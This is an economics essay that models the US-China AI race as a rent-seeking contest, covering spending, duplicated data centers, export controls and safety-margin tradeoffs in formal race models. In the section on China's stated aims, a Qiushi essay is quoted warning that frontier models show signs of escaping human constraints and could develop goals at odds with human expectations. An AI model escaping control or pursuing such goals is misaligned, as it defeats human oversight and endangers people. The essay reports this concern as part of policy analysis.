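# The US-China AI race as a rent-seeking contest

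## How a rent-seeking contest works, and what prize the US and China are said to want

Rent-seeking theory studies people who spend resources on capturing wealth instead of creating it. Economists developed it in the 1960s and 1970s to explain the hidden costs of tariffs, monopolies and lobbying, but its central model fits any contest in which all the contestants spend resources but only the winner gets the prize. The competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) may be such a contest. Both countries put large amounts of money, electricity and talent into AI, and many people in Washington believe that whichever country gets far enough ahead will dominate the other.

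The race involves two contests that are easy to confuse. The US and China compete for dominance, while companies in each country compete for favors from their own government, such as subsidies, contracts and lighter regulation. A company can win these favors by warning about the international contest, so heavy lobbying is weak evidence that the two states are really racing.

### Rents and rent-seeking

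A rent is what someone gains from an activity beyond the minimum needed to get them to do it, and it usually comes from a protected or dominant position. If a taxi driver would work for $200 a day but earns $300 because the city issues very few licenses, the extra $100 is a rent. Rent-seeking means spending resources to capture such a gain, for example by paying a lobbyist to keep licenses scarce.

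The American economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967 that other economists were undercounting the cost of monopolies and tariffs. They measured the harm from higher prices but treated the monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers. But firms will spend money to get that profit, other people will spend money to stop them, and none of this spending produces anything. Anne Krueger named the practice "rent-seeking" in 1974. One of her examples was India, where the government handed out licenses for imported inputs in proportion to each firm's factory capacity, so a firm could get more licenses by building capacity it had no use for.

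Most AI spending is unlike that idle plant, because a model that writes software is useful whoever owns it. Rent-seeking theory applies only to spending meant to put one country ahead of the other, and the prize is only what the winner gets beyond what the loser gets. If AI made both countries $5 trillion richer and gave the leader another $1 trillion, the prize would be $1 trillion.

### Tullock's contest

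In 1980 Tullock put the problem into a formula. Two sides spend x₁ and x₂, and side 1 wins with probability

x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)

Economists use a contest success function to relate each side's spending to its chance of winning. The exponent r on spending, called the contest's decisiveness, sets how strongly a small lead in spending raises that chance. At r = 1, a side that does 60% of the spending has a 60% chance of winning, as in a raffle. At r = 2, the same share gives it about a 69% chance.

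Neither side gets its money back, so with a prize worth V, side 1 can expect a net gain of V · x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ) − x₁. It should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected prize. In symbols:

r · V · x₁ʳ⁻¹ · x₂ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)² = 1

Two equal contestants end up spending the same amount, x. The left side of the equation then simplifies to rV/(4x), which gives x = rV/4. Together they spend rV/2, so the dissipation (the share of the prize that their combined spending uses up) is r/2. This holds for r up to 2. Above that, the formula has each contestant spending more than V/2, the value of an even chance at the prize, so either would do better to stay out.

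If the prize is worth $1,000 billion and r = 1, each side spends $250 billion, so together they use up half the prize's value. Each still has an even chance of winning, the same as if both had spent one dollar. They don't stop at $100 billion each because either side could then spend another $1 billion and raise its chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth about $2.5 billion. That gain shrinks as both spend more, and an extra $1 billion stops bringing in more than it costs when each side is spending $250 billion. At r = 2, each side spends $500 billion, and together they use up the prize's entire value.

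The US and China may not value the prize equally. At r = 1, each side spends in proportion to the value it places on the prize. If China values it at $500 billion while the US still values it at $1,000 billion, US spending falls to about $222 billion and Chinese spending to about $111 billion.

| Prize's worth to US / to China ($ billion) | r | US spends | China spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
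| 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.5 | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 1 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 / 500 | 1 | 222 | 111 | 333 |
| 1,000 / 100 | 1 | 83 | 8 | 91 |

In the bottom row, the US values the prize as much as in the other rows, but it spends a third of what it would against a rival that valued the prize equally, because China spends so little. How much the US should spend therefore depends heavily on how much China actually values the prize.

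With more rivals, total spending takes up more of the prize's value. With n equal players and r = 1, total spending is V(n−1)/n, so five players would spend $800 billion competing for a $1,000 billion prize. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) shows that total spending also depends on what the players can see. When they move one after another and observe earlier spending, the early movers spend more to discourage the later ones, and five such players together outspend 24 who choose at the same time. With two equal players, the order of moves makes no difference.

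In an all-pay auction, unlike in Tullock's contest, the higher spender always wins. Each side therefore has to keep its bid unpredictable, and two equal sides together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth.

### Patent races and prisoner's dilemmas

A patent race is mathematically similar to a rent-seeking contest. Several firms pay for research, one gets the patent, and the others get nothing for their money. But the winner of a patent race has made something new, and the public usually wants the effort. Hinnosaar finds that making effort visible raises total effort, which is a reason to publish a leaderboard in a research competition but to keep spending hidden in a rent-seeking contest. The AI competition is partly both, since the same data center can serve hospitals and help the US stay ahead of China.

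The other model people use is the prisoner's dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a RAND Corporation study that applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a competent human. In a prisoner's dilemma each side has two options, and racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In a Tullock contest each side chooses how much to spend, and the best amount depends on how much the rival spends. With a prize of $1,000 billion and r = 1, the best reply to a rival who spends $10 billion is to spend $90 billion. The best reply to $250 billion is $250 billion, to $640 billion it is $160 billion, and to $1,000 billion it is nothing. A side can therefore deter its rival by spending enough, which cannot happen in a prisoner's dilemma. In both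 models, the two sides would gain from mutual restraint.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests* (Naudé, Gries and Dimitri, 2024) uses contest theory to model teams competing to build AGI while a government tries to steer them toward a better and safer result. It finds that much may depend on what the teams want and on whether there is a "second prize" for an intermediate outcome. Under Tullock's formula, a second prize would reduce spending because the contestants compete only for the difference between the two prizes. If the winner gets $1,000 billion and the runner-up $600 billion, that difference is $400 billion, and at r = 1 each spends $100 billion instead of the $250 billion each would spend if the runner-up got nothing.

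### Is there one big prize?

Much US policy assumes that only the winner gets a prize worth having. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that line back through several years of industry and government rhetoric. According to the same article, senior officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give the first country to get it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good.

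The argument for such an advantage starts with AI that does AI research. Each generation of systems helps build a better one, so progress speeds up and a lead of a few months widens until the other side cannot close it. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, write that analysts fear a country with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might then locate its adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defense that lets nothing through, making the adversary's nuclear deterrent worthless. In Tullock's terms, this is a contest with an enormous V and a very high r. In theory, the rivals in such a contest will spend up to the full value of the prize.

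Each step is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Others expect spies to erase any lead. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) gives the atomic bomb as a precedent. Many of the people who built it thought it would give the United States a lasting advantage, but the American monopoly lasted four years. Drexel also concedes that "breakaway dominance" is unlikely. This concession is somewhat more credible because Drexel, a fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, wants the US to compete harder with China over the values built into AI.

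Drexel gives two reasons for it. The first, that even bullish researchers were losing faith in a sudden takeoff in June 2026, has held up less well. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November the heads of Chinese labs were talking openly about AI that improves itself, and the company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The second reason, that Chinese labs trail American ones by only months and at a fraction of the cost, looks stronger than it did. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked fourth among 189 models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them.

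Zhou Li (周力, 2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance") that cheap open models threaten companies that rely on closed ones for "excess returns" (超额收益). Excess returns are rents. A follower who gives away a nearly equal product makes the prize smaller for whoever wins it, so the follower does not need to win.

The value of a lead of a few months depends on the pace of AI progress. If progress is steady, a short lead is a modest rent that its holder must keep spending to renew. In a runaway takeoff, the same few months might decide the whole contest, in which case copying the leader quickly would not help the follower. This question is unsettled and accounts for much of the disagreement about the size of the prize, V.

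In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, disputes another assumption, that the race has a single finish line. Kahl separates at least four fields of competition: the most advanced models, the computing power to train and run them, influence over the technologies and standards the rest of the world adopts, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not bring a lead in the others. American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%, but Chinese firms may well do better at spreading cheap models abroad and at putting AI into machines. Kahl expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" with no overall winner.

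In a contest model, treating the race as contests in separate fields would replace one large prize with several smaller ones, which the two countries value differently. That should lower spending, but only where one country cares less about a field or where a lead in it brings less than people had supposed. Four separate prizes of $250 billion, valued equally by both countries and each with r = 1, draw exactly as much total spending as one prize of $1,000 billion.

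### What China says it wants

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, goes further than Kahl. In "The most dangerous fiction", a paper quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the US-China race for global dominance lacks a second. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. China's leaders, they wrote, wanted AI mainly to move the economy away from low-cost exports. They did see a real race to AGI, but among American companies.

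Chinese planning documents largely bear this out. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, contains no mention of AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It is about getting AI into use across industries, with economic growth and an aging population as the pressing concerns. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does bring up the subject, but only to promise that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests something more like electricity than like a bomb. Transformer also notes that the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would require. (The article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not an independent check on his argument.)

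The most recent statement is Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), written in November for *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan describes AI as a strategic technology that is reshaping the international balance of power, but does not discuss beating the United States or being first to any goal. Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. In response, Qing Yuan proposes cooperation, starting with less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

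There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Qing Yuan also condemns unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, as one would expect from a country short of advanced chips, whatever its ambitions. jacquesthibs points out that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown and that some readers take it for the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Official Chinese debate also happens in private. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messaging and successive drafts of rules, so the evidence is more circumstantial than it would be for Washington.

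There is also decent evidence that China wants to lead in AI. In 2017 its State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master high-end chips and foundational software, the two things American companies could most easily withhold. Zhou writes that all the major countries treat AI as a way to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of future development, and makes no exception for China. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, though they have far less money for it than their American rivals. Drexel writes that Beijing spends tens of billions of dollars a year on tools, platforms and standards that suit its political priorities, and that these are spreading abroad.

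Most of this evidence suggests that China wants to be strong in AI, stop depending on American chips and sell its technology to the world. Very little of it suggests a plan for permanent dominance through superintelligence. If this reading is right, China is competing hard for a prize worth less to it than "global dominance" is to Washington, and the rows of the table with unequal prizes describe the contest between the states better than the rows with equal ones.

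American behavior is one thing that could change that. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of an AI race takes hold. The contest model gives a rough idea of what this would cost the United States. If China values the prize at $500 billion, the US wins two times out of three and has an expected gain of about $444 billion. If American officials persuade China that the prize is worth the full $1,000 billion, the US spends more, wins only half the time, and its expected gain drops to $250 billion.

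## How much AI spending in the US and China is duplicated

Nobody has measured how much AI spending repeats a rival's work. Existing figures cover what companies and governments have promised, what they have built, and how much more they build than they would without competitors. Stargate is the project that American officials and companies most often tie to the race with China.

### Stargate

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced the Stargate Project in January 2025, saying it would "secure American leadership in AI". According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a new company planned to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, including $100 billion "immediately". The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and SoftBank was responsible for the financing.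 The announcement mentions no government money.

Six months later the new company had yet to make a deal for a single data center, according to PYMNTS's *Stargate Dials Back Near-Term Goal Amid Disagreement Over Data Center Sites*. Stargate has since become a label for seven sites where developers put up the buildings, Oracle or SoftBank owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives their state in April 2026, based partly on satellite images:

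| Site | Planned gigawatts | Owner of the chips | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Oracle | 0.6 running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Oracle | First roof going on |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Oracle | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SoftBank | Steel frame and roof |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Oracle | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Oracle | Foundations |
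| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | SoftBank | Some land cleared |

The planned total of more than 9 gigawatts is close to New York City's peak electricity demand. Epoch AI projects that the Milam County site will cost $32.5 billion, or about $27 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the capacity running in April cost roughly $16 billion, though more money had gone into the half-built sites. Work at Abilene, the only site in operation, began in the spring of 2024, well before the Stargate announcement.

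Progress since then has been uneven. The Shackelford County site was well under construction in October, and Texas approved a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant for it in November (Thomas 2026, Cleanview newsletter). Power is late in New Mexico, and Oracle has given notice of force majeure (a contract clause that excuses a company when events are outside its control), according to GenK's *Siêu dự án trí tuệ nhân tạo Stargate* (2026). OpenAI discussed revising its expected 2027 capacity after the November elections, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

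OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* quotes an OpenAI executive as saying the company had put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900-megawatt site, so OpenAI's withdrawal does not seem to have reduced total construction.

The largest deal came outside the seven sites. In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to take about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in Pike County, Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, with the first 0.8 gigawatts due in 2028. OpenAI pays only as finished capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. The chipmaker Nvidia bears much of the risk. If OpenAI withdraws and SB Energy has to sell,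 Nvidia will reportedly cover a loss of up to $105 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Two days before the Ohio announcement, *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia had cut its backstop for OpenAI from $250 billion to under $120 billion.

The government's part is easiest to see in Ohio. w.media's *U.S. DoE and DoC partner with SoftBank and AEP* (2026) reports that the campus stands on federal land, at a former uranium enrichment plant that the Departments of Energy and Commerce are redeveloping with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio. Utility Dive reports that the gas plant has $33.3 billion of Japanese funding under a trade agreement with the United States. Washington is therefore contributing land and diplomacy, while private companies and Japan provide most of the money.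 Japan promised its share as part of a bargain over tariffs, so the money isn't free to Americans.

### What American companies spend, and how much is too much

Stargate's $500 billion, spread evenly over four years, is $125 billion a year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $381 billion on capital investment in 2025 and forecast about $755 billion for 2026. They spent $155 billion in 2022. These totals are worldwide and include some warehouses and offices, as well as Oracle's share of Stargate. The 2026 forecast equals about 2.4% of US GDP, while investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%.

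Stargate's delays are not typical of the rest of this spending. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers site by site, disputes reports that half of the data centers planned for 2026 are late or canceled. Its forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America changed by about 1% over six months.

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates how much of the AI investment boom is excessive. It treats the boom as a contest among firms in a market where a few winners will take most of the revenue. If one firm invests another $10 billion, part of its gain is new value, because AI gets better or cheaper. The rest comes from taking customers from its rivals and lowering their chances of becoming dominant. The firm earns income from both, but only the first is a gain to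 the economy, so the firm keeps investing after the new value has stopped covering the cost. Because its rivals do the same, much of the extra spending cancels out, leaving each firm with more data centers but about the same chance of becoming dominant as before.

Total spending also depends on how many dominant positions there are. Rungcharoenkitkul cites a 1996 model by Derek Clark and Christian Riis of a rent-seeking contest with several winners. In that model with r = 1, five equal firms competing for two positions worth $500 billion each would spend a total of $675 billion, compared with $800 billion if they competed for a single position worth $1,000 billion.

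In the BIS model, firms also hurry to invest because committing early gives them a head start. They borrow to do so, and they also finance one another. A chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, which promises to buy the investor's chips or computing power. If revenue then disappoints, many owners have to sell specialized equipment at once when few outsiders want it, and the bust is deeper if the boom was larger.

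Using company accounts and disclosed deals, Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that investment is around 1.5 times the efficient level, so a third of it is excess. Where demand is less elastic (customers buy little more when prices fall), the ratio is around three, and two-thirds is excess. This fits the model, in which a firm's revenue has to come mostly from its rivals if extra capacity brings in few new sales. Crudely applying the two ratios to the $755 billion forecast for 2026 gives an excess of about $250 billion or $500 billion.

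These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a few firms will take most of the market, and cheap open models may prevent that. The range from 1.5 to three is also wide, so it is better evidence that contest pressure is large than of any particular amount.

The contestants in this model are companies. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would compete for dominant positions even if China had no AI industry, and the model's result does not separate what they spend to beat each other from what they spend to beat China. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) explains the boom without mentioning national rivalry as a motive. It argues that falling behind could put a firm out of business, while investing too much only costs it money. Chinese competition could raise or lower American investment. *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (Stanford Economic Review, 2026) notes that a low-cost entrant such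 as DeepSeek reduces the reward for leading by shortening the time a leader can collect monopoly profits, but may also make firms race harder to stay in front.

### China's duplicate data centers

China spends far less on AI than the US. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year, with the government providing more than half. Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, one of the biggest plans by a Chinese company, while Meta spent $72 billion in 2025 alone.

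That puts a ceiling on duplication between the two countries, because the amount of American work China repeats cannot be larger than China's own budget. Even if every yuan had gone on copying, about $90 billion of a combined $470 billion or so in 2025 would have been duplicate, roughly a fifth. The lower BIS ratio implies a larger excess among the five American companies in the same year, about $127 billion. (The race could still waste money in other ways, for instance if American firms spend more than they otherwise would to stay ahead of China.)

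Most of the duplication that Chinese officials complain about is between Chinese provinces. After ChatGPT appeared, local governments whose income from property had collapsed turned to AI data centers. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 such projects in two years, and that, by Chinese press estimates, up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. Some centers were too far from their users, or had chips suited to training models when customers wanted to run finished ones. Some developers seem to have wanted mainly the cheap land, loans and subsidized electricity that came with a data center. This resembles Krueger's example of idle factories in India, and it is part of the contest for favors inside China, so it is weak evidence of how hard China is racing the United States.

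At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to go into AI, computing power and electric cars. A month later China's planning agency warned against disorderly competition in AI and against following the crowd. The central government had already tried to steer data centers into eight regional hubs under a 2022 plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", and in 2025 it was working on a national network to sell spare capacity. This is evidence that the waste was real, but also that Beijing can tell local governments to stop, which Washington mostly cannot do. The figures on idle capacity are well over a year old, and it is unclear how much of that capacity is still idle.

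### A second chip industry

Chinese AI developers could be short of computing power even while data centers sat idle. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. China has responded by building its own versions of what Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML already produce. In 2024 it set up a third state chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

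The embargo makes it expensive for China to copy advanced chips, because its factories have to use older machines that take more steps and spoil more chips. Huawei's 2025 rival to Nvidia's best server rack linked 384 chips where Nvidia used 72, and it drew about four times the power for less than twice the computation. China's spending on making its own advanced chips is the clearest case of duplication between the two countries, because it could have bought better chips for less if both governments had allowed it.

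US export controls are only one reason China spends money on its own chip supply chain. China set up its first chip fund in 2014, before the controls, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell. By then Beijing wanted independence for its own sake, so lifting the controls would probably not end the spending. A second supply chain also gives the rest of the world some insurance against a war or an earthquake in Taiwan.

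Export controls can lower total spending in Tullock's contest. With the $1,000 billion prize and r = 1, suppose the controls force China to pay $2 for what costs the United States $1. Each country then spends about $222 billion instead of $250 billion, and the United States wins two times out of three. China spends less because its money buys half as much, and the United States spends less because its rival is weaker. This assumes that the controls don't change how much China values the prize. If being cut off convinces Chinese leaders that the prize is worth about 15% more to them, total spending returns to $500 billion, and more of it duplicates work that others have already done.

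### Are data centers useful whoever wins?

Defenders of the spending reply that the data centers, power plants and software built in an AI race, unlike the missiles built in an arms race, are useful to people whoever wins. This is a good objection, but how much these assets reduce the waste depends on who benefits from them.

Suppose that spending in the contest for the $1,000 billion prize produces useful by-products worth 60% of the amount spent. If outsiders get the by-products, the two sides have no reason to change their plans. Together they spend $500 billion, the by-products are worth $300 billion, and the net waste is $200 billion. If the spenders keep the by-products, each dollar costs them only 40 cents, so each side raises its spending from $250 billion to $625 billion, where its net cost is again $250 billion. Together they spend $1,250 billion and get $750 billion back, so the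 net waste is $500 billion, the same as with no by-products.

| Who gets the by-products | Each side spends ($ billion) | Total | By-products | Net waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (there are none) | 250 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Outsiders | 250 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Half outsiders, half spenders | 357 | 714 | 429 | 286 |
| The spenders | 625 | 1,250 | 750 | 500 |

A company that rents out its data centers keeps much of the benefit, and its customers get the rest through better or cheaper services. A government that cares about its citizens counts those customers' gains as its own, so it sees nearly all the domestic benefit as a by-product it keeps. In a contest between states, the usefulness of data centers may therefore be mostly a reason to spend more. Models that anyone can download come closer to the second row.

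The 60% is an assumption, and it could be too generous for AI equipment. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports technical estimates that the chips last one to three years, partly because newer chips quickly make them uneconomic. Cloud companies assume five or six years in their accounts. Unlike Britain's railways after the mania of the 1840s, the chips will not remain useful for decades after a bust, though the buildings, power plants and transmission lines might.

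Research differs from equipment because a second laboratory's work on the same problem is partly duplicate and partly insurance against the first one's failure. If each laboratory has an independent 50% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. The second laboratory's work is worth more when it tries a different method. Chinese developers, short of chips, have had to look for ways to train models with less computing power, and DeepSeek published many of the ones it found.

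Economists also usually worry that firms do too little research, because other firms learn from it without paying. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) compares this benefit with the business that innovating firms take from their rivals. Using two decades of data on American companies, it finds that the benefit was much larger, with the return to society at least twice the return to the firm. This is probably the best evidence against treating the AI race as mostly waste. It applies much better to AI research than to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on chips and buildings, since a rival learns very little from another company's data center.

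The fall in technology shares in the autumn of 2026 doesn't settle how much AI spending is wasted, because share prices reflect the profits that investors expect owners to keep. If competition passes most of the value of AI on to its users, shares can fall even though the spending is worthwhile for everyone else. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, and chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters attributed the November 5 fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. The falls do fit the warning in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* that companies competing for a few dominant positions had left themselves exposed to disappointing revenue.

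## Why rivals give up safety margins, and what agreements could change

A safety margin is the testing, safeguards and time a developer uses to lower the risk of a disaster. Unlike building a duplicate data center, cutting the safety margin lowers the chance that anyone enjoys the prize, and people outside the contest bear part of the harm.

Suppose a disaster would destroy the prize in the earlier $1,000 billion contest at r = 1. If the chance of avoiding disaster is 95%, the prize is worth $950 billion on average. The two sides together spend half of that, leaving a joint surplus of $475 billion. If they cut their safety margins until the chance is 80%, the prize is worth $800 billion on average, they spend $400 billion, and their surplus falls to $400 billion. Because their spending also falls, the more dangerous race would look better if judged only by how much money is wasted.

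The $75 billion loss excludes harm to outsiders and the gains both sides would have made from AI even without winning. If AI would make each country $5 trillion richer whoever led, and a disaster would destroy that too, the same 15-point drop costs the two countries another $1.5 trillion.

Either side may still gain by cutting its margin. Suppose that doing so makes a side's spending go 50% further in the contest but takes 7.5 points off the chance of avoiding disaster. With spending unchanged, the two sides can expect these shares of the prize:

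| Who cuts safety | Chance of avoiding disaster | US expects ($ billion) | China expects ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95% | 475 | 475 |
| US only | 87.5% | 525 | 350 |
| Both | 80% | 400 | 400 |

Cutting safety margins adds $50 billion to a side's expected payoff, whatever the other side does. This makes safety a prisoner's dilemma, even though spending in the same contest is not one. But if each side would also lose $5 trillion in a disaster, cutting costs it an expected $375 billion, far more than the $50 billion gain, and neither side should do it. Cutting breaks even when that additional loss is about $667 billion. A well-informed country would therefore cut its margins only if the prize were large compared with everything else a disaster would destroy. A company has less reason to hold back, because most of the harm would fall on people who don't own it.

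### The 2016 model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this trade-off in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends their model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). Its speed is c − s, the fastest team wins, and only the winner's safety matters. The teams' "enmity" e measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. At e = 0.4, a rival's victory would be 40% as bad.

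Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader, whose safety level is s, is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake by setting its safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader has to keep s low enough that the second team gains nothing by overtaking. The highest such level is s = Δ/e, or full safety if the lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3, the winner runs a 70% risk of disaster if e = 1 and a 40% risk if e = 0.5.

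More teams increase the risk because the top two are usually closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. These levels are far too high to take literally, since the model treats zero safety effort as certain disaster, but the comparisons are useful. Bova and colleagues show that if firms pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes, the effect is the same as lowering e, because losing hurts less and firms can therefore put more effort into safety.

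The teams in this model could be companies or countries.

### What 2026 research adds about companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

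That could not happen in Tullock's contest, where a player who expects to lose money can stay out and lose nothing. But staying out of an AI race does not protect a firm from a disaster that a rival causes. As Dziuda puts it in a UChicago Harris article (2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two firms that can see each other's progress will stop advancing. Each firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's, while the more advanced firm's progress creates a risk of disaster for both. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. It will continue if, for example, another month of progress would raise its profits by 3% against a rival that stood still but also bring a 2% chance of disaster. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it would rather stop, provided its rival does too.

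If both firms see everything immediately, neither goes past that point. The first to stop knows that the other will notice and then have nothing to gain by continuing alone. They still go at least as far as a monopolist would.

If a firm would learn that its rival had stopped only after a long delay, both may race until disaster is certain. With a shorter delay they do stop, but later than if they could learn immediately, because each would like the other to stop first.

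Distrust can do the same damage. Fudenberg and Koh model a race that two rational firms would both prefer to stop immediately, but each firm suspects its rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, rational firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. Better monitoring can hurt at moderate trust, because it reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

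Armstrong and colleagues found in 2016 that knowing more about rivals can raise the risk. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result because the teams in the 2016 model learn who is ahead and choose their level of safety only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival stop and respond. Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that stopping is permanent and that everyone agrees on the size of the risk, neither of which is true of AI companies. They write about firms, though a footnote suggests that the model may also fit the US and China.

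### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan distinguishes two reasons why companies go too fast. They are competing for a commercial prize, and each counts only part of the danger its own speed creates, because a disaster at one lab hurts them all. Gan models three labs going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute (chips, data centers and electricity) to use for making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research before the most dangerous stage.

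Arriving early improves a lab's chance of the prize, with a year's head start multiplying its odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan then removes each reason for speed in turn:

| What the labs respond to | Compute for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, and only a third of the danger each creates | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest, and all of the danger each creates | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
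| No contest, and a third of the danger each creates | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A gap of 69 percentage points separates racing from a common rule. It has two causes: the contest itself, and labs' failure to count all the danger they create. Removing the contest first closes 63 points of the gap, or 91%. If labs are first made to count all the danger, removing the contest closes only 27 points, or 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap.

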